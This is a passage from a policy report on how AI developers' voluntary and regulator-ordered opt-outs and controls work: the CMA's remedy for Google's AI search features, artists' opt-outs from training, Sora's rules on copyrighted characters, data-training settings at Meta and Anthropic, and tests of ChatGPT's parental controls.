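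Under the notes, Google may not get round an opt-out by, for example, knowingly paying another company to crawl the site, but it may use open-source datasets that contain the same pages, as long as whoever compiled the data obtained it legally. Many publishers objected, and some pointed out that the legality of such datasets is often in dispute. The CMA replied that anyone can use open datasets, and that its concern was with the pages Google collects through its position in search. That reasoning makes sense for a competition regulator, but the opt-out covers only one route by which Google can obtain the work of a publisher who wants it kept out of AI training altogether.

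The requirement also bars Google from retaliating against opted-out pages by lowering them in the ordinary search results or removing their snippets. Google may still promote the benefits of staying in and negotiate deals with publishers over whether they use the controls.

### Why the CMA rejected separate crawlers

Many publishers instead asked the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for ordinary search and AI, because Googlebot collects pages for both. A newspaper could then have blocked the AI crawler by technical means, and its server records would have shown how often each crawler visited. Supporters included the BBC, the Guardian's owner and Cloudflare.

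The CMA judged that separate crawlers and better controls would be about equally effective. Google can pass a page from one internal system to another after collecting it. A separate crawler would not reveal these transfers, so the CMA would have to inspect Google's systems under either remedy.

Its second argument was about cost. Google called separation "an extreme structural remedy". Some publishers replied that Google already runs several crawlers, and a trade association added that Microsoft and OpenAI run separate ones too. The CMA thought the comparison was misleading because Googlebot operates at a much larger scale. In May 2025 Googlebot made about half of all web crawls, compared with 3.3% for Googlebot-Image and 4.3% for Google's other crawlers combined. A second crawler the size of Googlebot would add only a little to each site's costs, but those costs would add up across the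 billions of sites in Google's index.

The CMA's first argument is correct but incomplete. Separate crawlers would have let publishers refuse without depending entirely on Google's cooperation, which they still cannot do. A publisher that blocks a crawler at least knows that the crawler did not get the page. Under the chosen remedy, a publisher sends Google a request, and the CMA checks whether Google has honoured it. The CMA also based part of its cost comparison on Google's estimates, which several respondents doubted, though it used other evidence too and treated Google's figures only as a rough guide to magnitude.

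### Google's other objections

Google argued that page-level controls would force it to re-crawl sites constantly, which would burden both Google and publishers. The CMA found no evidence for this and noted that Google already offers page-level tags for other purposes. But it gave Google nine months to build the page-level control, compared with six for everything else.

Publishers had asked Google to split Google-Extended so that they could refuse training and grounding separately. Google's second objection was that a publisher could then free-ride by letting Gemini look up its articles, to keep the visits this brings, while withholding them from the training that makes Gemini possible. Several publishers saw these as separate uses with different prices and wanted to negotiate over each.

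The CMA kept Google-Extended as a single token because it had seen no evidence that splitting it would address its concerns, not because it accepted the free-riding argument. A publisher that wants to stay out of training must therefore also give up grounding in the Gemini apps. In search, however, a newspaper can block Google-Extended, which keeps its pages out of fine-tuning, and still appear in AI Overviews. Google objected to this combination, but the final design allows it.

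Google also warned of a "fragmented and inconsistent" search experience. It had more success with this argument when publishers asked to be able to leave AI Overviews and AI Mode separately. They feared that publishers who needed the visibility of AI Overviews would have to accept AI Mode as well. Google answered that the two were increasingly one product, and the CMA decided that more controls would make the system too complicated. In May 2026, while the CMA was finishing its decision, Google combined the two into a single AI search experience, a direction it had already described to the CMA. Publishers can now opt out of both or neither.

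The CMA dropped its expectation that Google publish figures on the accuracy of its AI answers after Google argued that this would put it at a disadvantage to rivals with no such duty. The CMA also decided against an independent audit at the outset, which several publishers had wanted and Google had called disproportionate.

### How voluntary controls made the order easier to justify

Because a conduct requirement must be proportionate, the CMA had to weigh its benefits against the burden on Google. It used Google's own controls as evidence that the burden would be small. Google-Extended already covered training, so extending it to fine-tuning would build on existing systems. The CMA also took Google's announcement in March that it was developing an opt-out for search as a sign that such controls were unlikely to be very onerous.

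In the pre-emption model in the previous section, a voluntary offer reduces what the public would gain from a law. In the CMA's assessment, Google's offer also reduced the apparent cost of the law, because Google could not easily call a control unworkable while announcing that it was building it. Other companies may conclude that they should offer less, or later. But the early offer may also have helped Google avoid a requirement to use separate crawlers, which would have been worse for the company. The CMA chose improved controls rather than separate crawlers because the controls would be cheaper, and by then Google was already working on them.

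The controls have also delayed a further rule. Publishers wanted the CMA to move quickly on fair payment for their work, and the CMA had planned to look at whether Google's terms were fair. *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google*, by the London law firm Macfarlanes, reports that the CMA will instead wait until the controls have been in place for a full year. The CMA said in its June decision that it would bring this work forward if needed. Otherwise, publishers will wait until at least December 2027 for any action on payment. The economic models predict this kind of delay, although here a binding control caused it, and Google did not have to offer anything beyond what the CMA ordered.

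### The Search Console control

Google began testing its new control on the day of the order, with a small group of website owners in the UK. The control is a switch in Search Console, the free service that shows site owners how their pages perform in Google. According to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*, the switch controls whether AI search features include the links and content of a property, which is a site or part of a site that the owner has registered in Search Console. Inclusion is the default. A site that opts out gets no visits from the AI features, but Google says the choice does not affect its ranking elsewhere in search.

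Google extended the switch gradually over the summer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) quotes Google's note that the switch had reached all websites worldwide by 31 August, three months before the UK deadline. The UK requirement covers only AI output shown to people in the UK, so Google went further than it had to.

In the UK, Google must keep offering the control until October 2030, unless the CMA changes or revokes the requirement. Everywhere else the control is still voluntary, and Google could narrow or withdraw it without anyone's permission. It may be reluctant to do so while the UK requirement lasts, because maintaining two systems costs money.

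Publishers also need to know what they would lose by opting out. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced new reports on how often a site's pages appear in AI features. Search Engine Journal noted that these reports showed impressions (how often a page appeared) but not clicks. Impressions alone could mislead a publisher, since a newspaper might appear in a million summaries and get few readers from them. The CMA expects Google to supply click-throughs and click-through rates as well, and to label visits from AI features so that publishers can judge the value of those visits. Under the CMA's notice, these duties apply from 3 December 2026.

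### Adoption figures and compliance reports

There are no official figures yet on how many publishers have opted out. Researchers can count the sites that list a crawler token because robots.txt files are public. The Search Console switch is in the site owner's private account, so only Google can count how many owners use it.

Under the CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice*, Google's first report covers 3 June to 3 December 2026 and is due on 3 January 2027. It must give data on the use of each control, such as how many publishers use it and on how many sites or pages. Google must also explain how it checks that the controls work, and a named officer must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to ensure the report is complete and accurate. The CMA plans to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version, but has not yet decided which figures will be public.

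This is a considerable improvement on Google-Extended as Google first offered it, when no outsider had the right to ask whether the company was honouring the token. The evidence still comes mainly from Google, though. The CMA can demand documents, commission an independent expert and open an investigation, but it has to notice a problem first, and publishers have few ways to detect one.

Even a precise adoption figure will be hard to interpret. Google says AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users, so a publisher that opts out disappears from a very prominent part of the results. Some respondents told the CMA that publishers would feel unable to take that risk. A low opt-out rate could therefore mean that publishers like appearing in AI answers, or that they dislike it but fear the consequences of leaving. The CMA intends to look at traffic and publishers' deals with Google as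 well as adoption, which should help distinguish these explanations.

### Data portability and the app store commitments

In June 2026, the CMA made it a legal duty for Google to provide its data-portability tool, and gave the company three months to comply. Google had not objected to the rule in principle. It said in its reply that it had introduced the tool in the UK "voluntarily" and that the proposed rule was proportionate.

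According to *The tiger awakes*, by the law firm Steptoe, the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google on their app stores on 10 February 2026 instead of imposing requirements. Both companies promised to be more open about how they review and rank apps and how they use app developers' data. Developers also got a way to request access to features of Apple's operating systems.

Two weeks later, Google cited those accepted commitments in its search reply as a reason to accept another set. The argument failed in that case, but it illustrates why a regulator might hesitate to accept the first set.

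### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 into whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition law. Its officials have been asking whether the new switch gives publishers a real choice. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, reports that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire in July asking whether they intended to opt out, what might persuade them to, and what they thought of the merger of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Answers were due by 28 August.

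The second question asks what prevents publishers from making a choice they might want to make, which adoption figures don't show. Stanciuc describes two unattractive options for publishers. They can stay in and supply material for summaries that may replace their own pages, or leave and give up space at the top of the results. The Commission has not yet announced a decision.

The European Commission fined Google €460 million in July 2026 under the EU's Digital Markets Act, over how Google treats nine of its own services in search. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, notes that AI Overviews do not appear in the decision's findings. The switch that publishers can now use in the EU exists because Google chose to extend a British remedy, and no EU ruling yet obliges Google to keep it.

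## Opt-outs promised to artists and rights holders

Publishers got a separate control over AI in Google Search only once the CMA was preparing an order. No regulator has done the same for artists, photographers and film studios, who have relied on lawsuits, bad publicity and developers' promises.

### Two schemes from outside the large developers

In November 2022 the art platform DeviantArt launched the image generator DreamUp and a "noai" tag to signal that images should not be used for AI training. At first artists had to opt out themselves, and many objected. DeviantArt soon opted out every picture on the site by default. In *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets*, the company added that it had never consented to other developers training on its members' images.

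The new default meant artists no longer had to opt out themselves, but it did not require anyone to obey the tag. Img2dataset, an open-source program for downloading large collections of images, skips pictures with the tag unless the person running it changes one setting.

Spawning, a start-up co-founded by the musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, asked developers directly to honor opt-outs. Its website let artists search LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion images that Stability AI had used in training its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Artists could then add their work to a Do Not Train registry. In December 2022 Stability AI said it would leave registered works out of the third version of Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, also supported the registry. By March 2023 Spawning had counted 80 million registered works, most of them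 submitted in bulk by platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock.

One entry in the registry could reach several developers, but only those that had promised to consult it. Artists could not verify that Stability AI had removed their work, because the company did not publish the training data for the third version of Stable Diffusion.

### OpenAI's image form

OpenAI built its own form instead, offering it in September 2023 when it announced its image generator DALL-E 3. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI over its use of books that same week, and artists were already suing Stability AI and others. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in DIYPhotography's *OpenAI lets artists opt out of AI training data* said artists had told the company they "don't always want their content to be used for training". OpenAI would therefore let them withhold their images from future models, but DALL-E 3 was already finished.

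Photographers had to submit each picture separately with a detailed description to opt out, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025). At three minutes per picture, a photographer with 2,000 published pictures would need 100 hours, and the opt-out would bind only OpenAI.

When OpenAI described its controls for creators the following May, it mentioned crawler permissions but not the image form. OpenAI's *Copyright disputes* page also has a form, but it accepts only reports of infringement, so photographers cannot use it just to keep their work out of training.

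### Media Manager

OpenAI made its most ambitious promise to creators in *Our approach to data and AI* (7 May 2024). It conceded that crawler permissions were "incomplete solutions", because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears and other people quote, remix and repost it. To deal with this, it said it was developing Media Manager, a tool that would let creators tell OpenAI which works they owned and whether it could train on them. OpenAI would then use machine learning to recognise those works, whether text, images, audio or video, across many sources. It aimed to have the tool in place "by 2025" and hoped it would set an industry standard.

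A tool that worked this way would have fixed the main faults of the earlier controls, because one registration would have covered every copy of a drawing, wherever it appeared. But it would have applied only to OpenAI unless other developers adopted it.

OpenAI was under pressure from copyright lawsuits and EU regulation when it made the announcement. *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (Goldman, 2024) reported the next day that eight American newspapers had just sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and that most of the copyright suits of the previous 18 months were still open. The EU was also about to adopt the AI Act. Aviya Skowron, head of policy and ethics at the research group EleutherAI, attributed the announcement to that act and to the EU's text and data mining exception. A post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright law blog, *Open AI’s vison for a social contract*, similarly argued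 that OpenAI had presented compliance with mandatory EU law as "a mission statement".

On that reading, Media Manager did not pre-empt regulation in Europe, where developers already had a duty to respect rights reservations. No US law required them to, and OpenAI maintained in the same announcement that training was fair use. Four weeks later, OpenAI (2024) cited the announcement in a letter to the US Copyright Office, which was preparing a series of reports on AI. The tool was still only planned, and OpenAI did not yet have to show that it worked.

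OpenAI missed its deadline for releasing Media Manager. A spokesperson had said in August 2024 that the tool was "still in development", and PetaPixel found no later update when it looked in January 2025. A former employee told TechCrunch, "I don't remember anyone working on it." BGR's *It's 2025 And OpenAI's AI Tool To Protect Creators Is Still Missing* (2025) also relays TechCrunch's reporting that someone outside OpenAI who coordinates work with the company had discussed the tool with it but received no updates since, and that a member of the legal team involved in the project had become a part-time consultant. BGR cautions that these people may not have known everything about the project, though their accounts are consistent with the lack of updates from OpenAI.

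There are less damning explanations. The task was hard, and a lawyer quoted by PetaPixel pointed out that even YouTube and TikTok struggle to identify copyrighted material. BGR's writer speculated that OpenAI might be waiting for the courts to settle what it may train on. But neither would have stopped OpenAI from announcing a delay. In July 2026 the original announcement was still online, with its 2025 goal and no progress update. OpenAI does amend old posts when it ends a product. It added a line to its 2025 posts about Sora, its video generator, saying Sora was no longer available.

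The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, relies on robots.txt, which OpenAI already supported. This may have removed one reason for OpenAI to finish the tool, but it cannot explain why the company had missed its deadline seven months earlier.

### Who should have to act

Ed Newton-Rex, who founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies developers who train only with permission, objected to Media Manager even as a plan. He told TechCrunch that "most creators will never even hear about it, let alone use it", and that developers would still cite it to defend training on everyone else's work. His objection applies to opt-outs in general. An illustrator has to know that a developer exists, find its control and use it correctly, then do the same for the next developer, and anyone who misses a step is treated as willing. A musician quoted by Goldman said that an opt-out ignores past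 use, and compared OpenAI to a burglar who has already robbed people and then asks them which items not to steal.

Developers reply that asking permission for everything would be unworkable. OpenAI also opposed a legal right to opt out. The British government had proposed a copyright exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's, but OpenAI's February 2025 response, published in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), asked for a broad exception without one.

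OpenAI said developers in the EU struggled to tell which works were off limits because there was no agreed technical standard, and that each new round of training would need another legal check for new reservations. It argued that requiring developers to buy licences would benefit the largest technology companies, which own huge stores of data and can afford more. Like Google, OpenAI also said an opt-out could not be applied to models already trained. In return, it accepted that developers should use lawfully obtained copies and take reasonable steps to prevent infringing outputs.

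The argument about cost is strong where a model learns from billions of items, many by untraceable authors, because no company could negotiate over each one. That is a reason to reject individual permission, but it has less force against an opt-out, where the owner acts first. The lack of a workable standard is a fairer objection to opt-outs, but OpenAI had promised to build a tool that might have become one. The deadline for that tool had passed eight weeks before OpenAI sent its response.

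OpenAI also warned that if owners could reserve their rights collectively and "easily", most copyrighted data might become unavailable for training. The company evidently expected many refusals if refusing were easy. Some might come from collective bodies acting for members who did not mind, so the warning does not prove that most creators object. But it is hard for OpenAI to treat low use of a laborious opt-out form as a sign of consent after giving that warning.

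Most of the 11,520 respondents to the UK consultation rejected the proposed copyright exception with an opt-out, according to the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many in the creative industries thought that opting out would be impractical and that the exception would devalue their work, while some in the AI sector thought it stricter than the rules abroad. Many individuals sent template letters, so the count reflects how well creators organised more than it reflects public opinion.

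In March 2026 the government said the exception was no longer its preferred option and that it would gather more evidence before changing the law. It also found that existing technical tools did not meet all rights holders' needs. The poor state of voluntary opt-outs probably made it harder to persuade creators to accept a legal one.

### Sora 2

In the same British response, OpenAI had urged the government to regulate what AI systems produce rather than what they train on, because outputs that copy protected work "raise clear concerns for copyright owners and artists". Seven months later, on 30 September 2025, it launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app. The app could produce clips of copyrighted characters unless their owners objected. OpenAI told studios and talent agencies about the opt-out process but would not accept a single request covering all of a studio's works.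 Owners had to report the specific violations they found, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*.

OpenAI protected real people much better than characters. According to its *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users could register their own face and voice, choose who might use them, withdraw permission at any time, and see every video that featured them, including other people's drafts. OpenAI also blocked most depictions of public figures and, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*, restricted uploads of images of realistic-looking people. So the company had already built an opt-in system for the same app when it chose an opt-out for characters.

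Clips soon appeared that drew on *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, and that legal experts predicted lawsuits if the policy stayed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed course within days. In *Sora update #1*, he promised owners "more granular control over generation of characters", similar to the opt-in system for people, including the power to bar a character entirely. He also said that OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who allowed use of their characters, and admitted that some unwanted clips might still get through.

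The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which follows AI copyright disputes, argued in *After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt-out to opt-in* (2025) that OpenAI had provoked the controversy to maximise coverage of the launch. Altman did write that the company had discussed the question at length beforehand, and the app topped the App Store charts. That is consistent with a deliberate plan, but also with a company that underestimated the reaction. Whether or not OpenAI planned it, the company benefited from the permissive opt-out rule while public interest was growing fastest.

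Altman's change applied to the videos people could make but not to training. On 27 October the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), which represents Japanese publishers and animation studios, asked OpenAI not to train on its members' works without permission. CODA said that Japanese copyright law generally requires prior permission, according to *OpenAIがSora 2を権利者のオプトアウト方式で公開* on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that tracks such disputes. OpenAI had told the British government that Japan proved a broad copyright exception does no harm, because Japanese music and animation had kept growing since the country adopted one in 2019. That exception covers uses that do not involve enjoying a work's ideas or feelings, and the disagreement is mainly about whether it covers a generator that imitates anime.

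American performers also kept up the pressure after Altman's post. United Talent Agency said in a statement that the future of creative industries depended on "controls, protections, and rightful compensation" (MPR News, 2025).

The rules for characters and for real people then moved in opposite directions:

| Date | Copyrighted characters | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Users may generate them until the owner reports a violation | Each person must authorise the use of their own likeness |
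| Early October 2025 | Altman promises owners control similar to opt-in | No change announced |
| December 2025 | Disney agrees to license more than 200 characters | No change announced |
| 23 March 2026 | No change announced | Users may upload photos of other people if they declare that those people consent |

The last change, described in OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), let people animate pictures of friends and relatives. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos, with further limits for children, and always added a watermark when users shared them. But it now relied on the uploader's word that the people pictured had consented. People who had registered their own likeness could see every video made with it, but someone in an uploaded photograph might never learn of the video.

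Disney's agreement went furthest towards permission in advance. It shows that a developer can license characters when a few known companies own them, which is much easier than licensing billions of web pages. The licence also required no cash fee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal consisted entirely of stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares. Disney had also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

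On 24 March 2026, one day after publishing its updated safety rules, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that downloads had fallen 45% by January and that no money had changed hands with Disney. In a statement to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, OpenAI cited focus and growing demand for computing power, not copyright. A Disney spokesperson quoted in The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* said the company respected the decision and would keep working with AI platforms that respect intellectual property. The app closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the date when other companies' API access to the model ends.

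### When pressure made a control stronger

DeviantArt and OpenAI both strengthened a control within days of a public outcry, so pressure can produce more than a token gesture. In both cases the people objecting could hurt the company quickly. DeviantArt relied on its artists for the pictures that drew visitors, while the studios objecting to OpenAI could point to particular clips of their characters and had the lawyers to sue over them.

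Media Manager's intended users had neither advantage. Nobody outside OpenAI can see whether a given drawing went into a training set, and illustrators are scattered and mostly cannot afford a lawsuit. The model of pre-emption described earlier predicts this difference, because a company has to offer more to opponents who can campaign easily. The model also fits OpenAI's loosening of protections for real people in Sora, since ordinary people whose relatives upload their photographs are even less organised than illustrators.

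Altman's promise to studios is harder to assess because Sora closed less than seven months after its launch. He had said that OpenAI would work out its approach to rights holders in Sora and then apply it to all its products.

Sora may return under another owner. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was looking for a way to bring it back. According to 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up founded by Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a former Dropbox finance chief, who wanted to turn Sora into a tool for professional film-makers. The two sides had not settled terms, including whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. If the start-up receives them, it will get everything Sora learned from the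 studios' films, but it will have to honour Altman's promises to the studios only if the contract says so.

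## Settings offered to users and parents

Like most illustrators, people who post on Facebook or type into a chatbot have little leverage over AI developers. Companies offer them settings, the best-documented of which let adults keep their data out of AI training and let parents limit what their children do with a chatbot.

### Meta's objection form

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's privacy regulator, which supervises it for the whole EU, that it planned to train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company use personal data without consent when it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effect on the people concerned, who may then object. Meta relied on this rule, so it had to offer a way to refuse.

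The Data Protection Commission raised several concerns, and Meta paused its AI training plan in June 2024, according to the regulator's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). Euronews (2025) gave "regulatory unpredictability" as the reason for the pause. In December 2024, the EU's privacy regulators issued general criteria for AI training. Meta came back with a revised plan and began training on 27 May 2025.

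Meta notified all its users in both years. After the delay, it gave them longer to respond, simplified the form and made it work inside its apps and in every European country, but it did not change the default. *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence* (2025), published on Iceland's government portal Ísland.is, warned users that silence would count as approval.

Even people who objected in time were only partly protected. As the Hamburg data protection authority explained in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), Meta could still use what other people had published about them, unless those people objected too. Someone without a Meta account had to fill in a separate form that asked for more detail and supporting documents. Objecting late could not undo past training, as heise online reported in *Meta is allowed to use your public data* (2025). The surest way for users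 to keep their posts out of training was to make them all private, since Meta did not train on private posts, but that meant giving up a public audience.

Regulators disagreed about whether this was enough. Belgian, Dutch and Hamburg authorities warned users about the plan. The law scholar Barczentewicz, in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, read the Irish statement as implying no objection to Meta's legal basis, but noted that Hamburg had sent Meta a formal "hearing letter". On 23 May the Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected a German consumer organisation's urgent application to stop the training. The judges gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private. Hamburg then dropped its plan for its own urgent proceedings.

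The form did not prevent a new law, because the law already existed, but it helped persuade a court that Meta could train on the posts of people who had not objected. The ruling came in summary proceedings, so it did not finally settle whether the training was legal. Meta had to report to the Irish regulator by October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked, but it has not published how many people objected.

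### Anthropic's change of terms

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began with a stricter default than Meta's. It trained on consumer conversations only if users had explicitly allowed it (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). On 28 August 2025 it announced that it would train on new and resumed chats unless users declined. The change covered free and paid personal accounts, including coding sessions, but not business, government or education customers.

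Existing Claude users saw a pop-up with a large black "Accept" button. A switch below it, in smaller print, allowed Anthropic to train on their chats and coding sessions. TechYes (2025) reported that the switch was already set to "On", so anyone who clicked "Accept" without changing it agreed to the training. A faint "Not now" button let users postpone the decision. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) gave the deadline as 28 September, but Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gives 8 October. After the deadline, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

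The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* (2025) acknowledges that Anthropic asked every user whether it could train on their chats, whereas OpenAI had left the equivalent ChatGPT setting on from the start. But Anthropic preselected the answer, so it is hard to infer much from a user's agreement. The article also argues that the design broke European law, under which a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. That argument holds only if Anthropic relies on consent, and Wheeler notes that the revised policy also invokes legitimate interest, the legal ground Meta used.

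If users agree to let Anthropic train on their chats, it can keep their data for up to five years, compared with 30 days if they decline. A chat from October 2025 could therefore help train models until October 2030. If a user later turns the setting off, Anthropic promises to leave earlier chats out of future training as well. However, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the data stays in training runs already under way and in finished models.

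Claude's model-training setting does not cover some conversations. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. It may also use flagged chats to train models for its safety team, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). A user who clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button sends Anthropic the whole conversation, which it may keep for five years. Anthropic does not train on chats in Claude's incognito mode.

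| | Meta's objection form in the EU | Anthropic's training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Adults' public posts | New and resumed consumer chats |
| Default | Training allowed | Switch preset to allow training |
| Time from plan to use | 14 months, with a regulator's review | About six weeks until the final deadline |
| What a refusal cannot reach | Material on other people's accounts; trained models | Flagged chats and feedback; trained models and runs in progress |
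| Published number of refusals | None | None |

The difference in speed matters most when a company wants to reverse a protection. Anthropic's original default was a voluntary protection, and the company withdrew it when it wanted the data, explaining that the chats would improve Claude's coding and reasoning and help it detect scams and abuse. No American law prevented the change, and its competitors already did the same. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) reports that by September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all collected conversations to improve their systems unless users opted out.

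### What OpenAI gave parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, while under legal and political pressure. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, had sued the company in August. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from seven chatbot companies, and two California bills on children and chatbots were awaiting the governor's signature. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* also listed lawsuits against Replika and Character.AI, two makers of companion chatbots, and European inquiries into whether AI systems protect children.

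OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it had consulted policymakers, including the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both were then deciding whether to let OpenAI restructure as a more conventional company, so it had a strong reason to satisfy them.

To use ChatGPT's parental controls, a parent invites a teenager to link accounts, and the teenager has to accept. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off voice, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's chats out of training. Linking also reduces graphic content, romantic or violent roleplay, and material about viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals, and only the parent can lift those restrictions. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent gets a notification.

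OpenAI also promised to tell parents if a teenager seemed to be in serious danger. Its software looks for signs of self-harm, and a small trained team reviews what it finds before contacting the parent by email, text message or phone notification. Parents cannot read the chats.

The sample settings screen that OpenAI published had both "Reduce sensitive content" and "Improve the model for everyone" switched on. The second setting allows training on the teenager's chats. The company chose the protective default where harm could lead to a lawsuit, but not where it wanted the data.

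In 2025 the extra protections depended on a parent linking the accounts. OpenAI has since reduced that dependence. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from signals such as activity times and conversation topics. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically applies protections to accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that teenagers without a linked parent also get these protections, but nobody receives alerts about those teenagers.

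### How many parents use the controls

OpenAI has not published how many families have linked accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed this number as unknown in August 2026. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families.

Older figures from social media suggest that few parents use supervision settings. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022, and that under 10% of those teenagers' parents had changed any settings, so fewer than one teenager in a hundred had a parent who adjusted anything. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate the same month that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's supervision tool, when about 20 million American teenagers used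 the app.

These numbers predate Instagram's Teen Accounts, which launched in September 2024 and apply restrictions by default. Chatbots may also worry parents more than photo-sharing did. Still, linking accounts on ChatGPT takes several steps, and a teenager can avoid the link by using ChatGPT without logging in. As with publishers' opt-outs, low use does not prove that parents are content.

### Tests of Instagram's teen tools

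The number of users would matter less if the tools worked by default. Instagram's tools have had the most outside scrutiny. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, tested them with dummy teen accounts in March 2025. Researchers from New York University and Northeastern University independently checked his tests in June and July, according to the campaign group Fairplay (2025).

Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children* (2025) reports that eight of 47 Instagram safety features worked as Meta had described and about 30 (64%) were ineffective. The Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk* reports that adults could easily message teenagers who did not follow them, although Meta claimed to block this. Béjar told the newspaper that Meta had "quietly changed, or removed" some of the tools it had promised.

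Meta told TIME that the report was "deeply subjective" and misunderstood how the tools worked. Deciding that a feature is ineffective does involve judgement, and the campaign groups behind the report were using it to call for new laws. But anyone with two test accounts can check whether a stranger can message a child's account.

NYU's Center for Cybersecurity later applied a similar approach to Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. According to the Social Science Research Council, the NYU researchers asked whether each feature did what the company described and whether a child could realistically use it. They judged 51 of 86 features (59%) broken, buried or missing, according to NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds*. That share is close to the Instagram result, even though the NYU team also failed features that worked but were too hard to find. Instagram's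 problems therefore look fairly typical of the industry.

### Tests of ChatGPT's controls

The Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's first parental controls with a simulated teen account in November 2025. It found weaknesses in age checks, delays before settings took effect, and exposure to risky content, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

Common Sense Media's institute ran the more informative test. It had already started testing ChatGPT when OpenAI launched the teen version on 18 August 2026. The researchers ran more than 4,000 prompts in all, using the same prompts and the same kinds of accounts before and after the launch. This let them measure what the new features changed, rather than just how the product behaved on one day.

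ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay, but its parental alerts did much worse. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would rather raise a false alarm than stay silent, but a system that needs weeks of history will miss a teenager who mentions suicide in a first conversation.

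After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. Teenagers could delete a word from the message box to leave the homework mode their parents had scheduled. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A child who lies about their age at sign-up may therefore never get the automatic protections.

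The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. The testers were not distressed teenagers, who may write differently. But the institute has little reason to be hostile to OpenAI. It takes money from the technology industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, and in 2025 a Common Sense Media director had called the first controls "a good starting point".

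### The case for letting families choose

OpenAI argues that no single rule suits every household. Its 2025 announcement calls the settings optional so that "families can choose what works best for them". OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* argues that young people should have AI for learning and creative work, with tools that families can use together.

Parents' wishes differ, and so do teenagers. A rule that suits a 13-year-old may be too strict for a 17-year-old preparing for university. Teenagers also have a claim to privacy, including from their parents. A gay teenager with hostile parents might be safer if those parents could not read the chats. OpenAI recognises this tension, but ranked teenagers' safety above their privacy and freedom in *Building towards age prediction* (2025). Its alerts are supposed to reveal a conversation only in an emergency.

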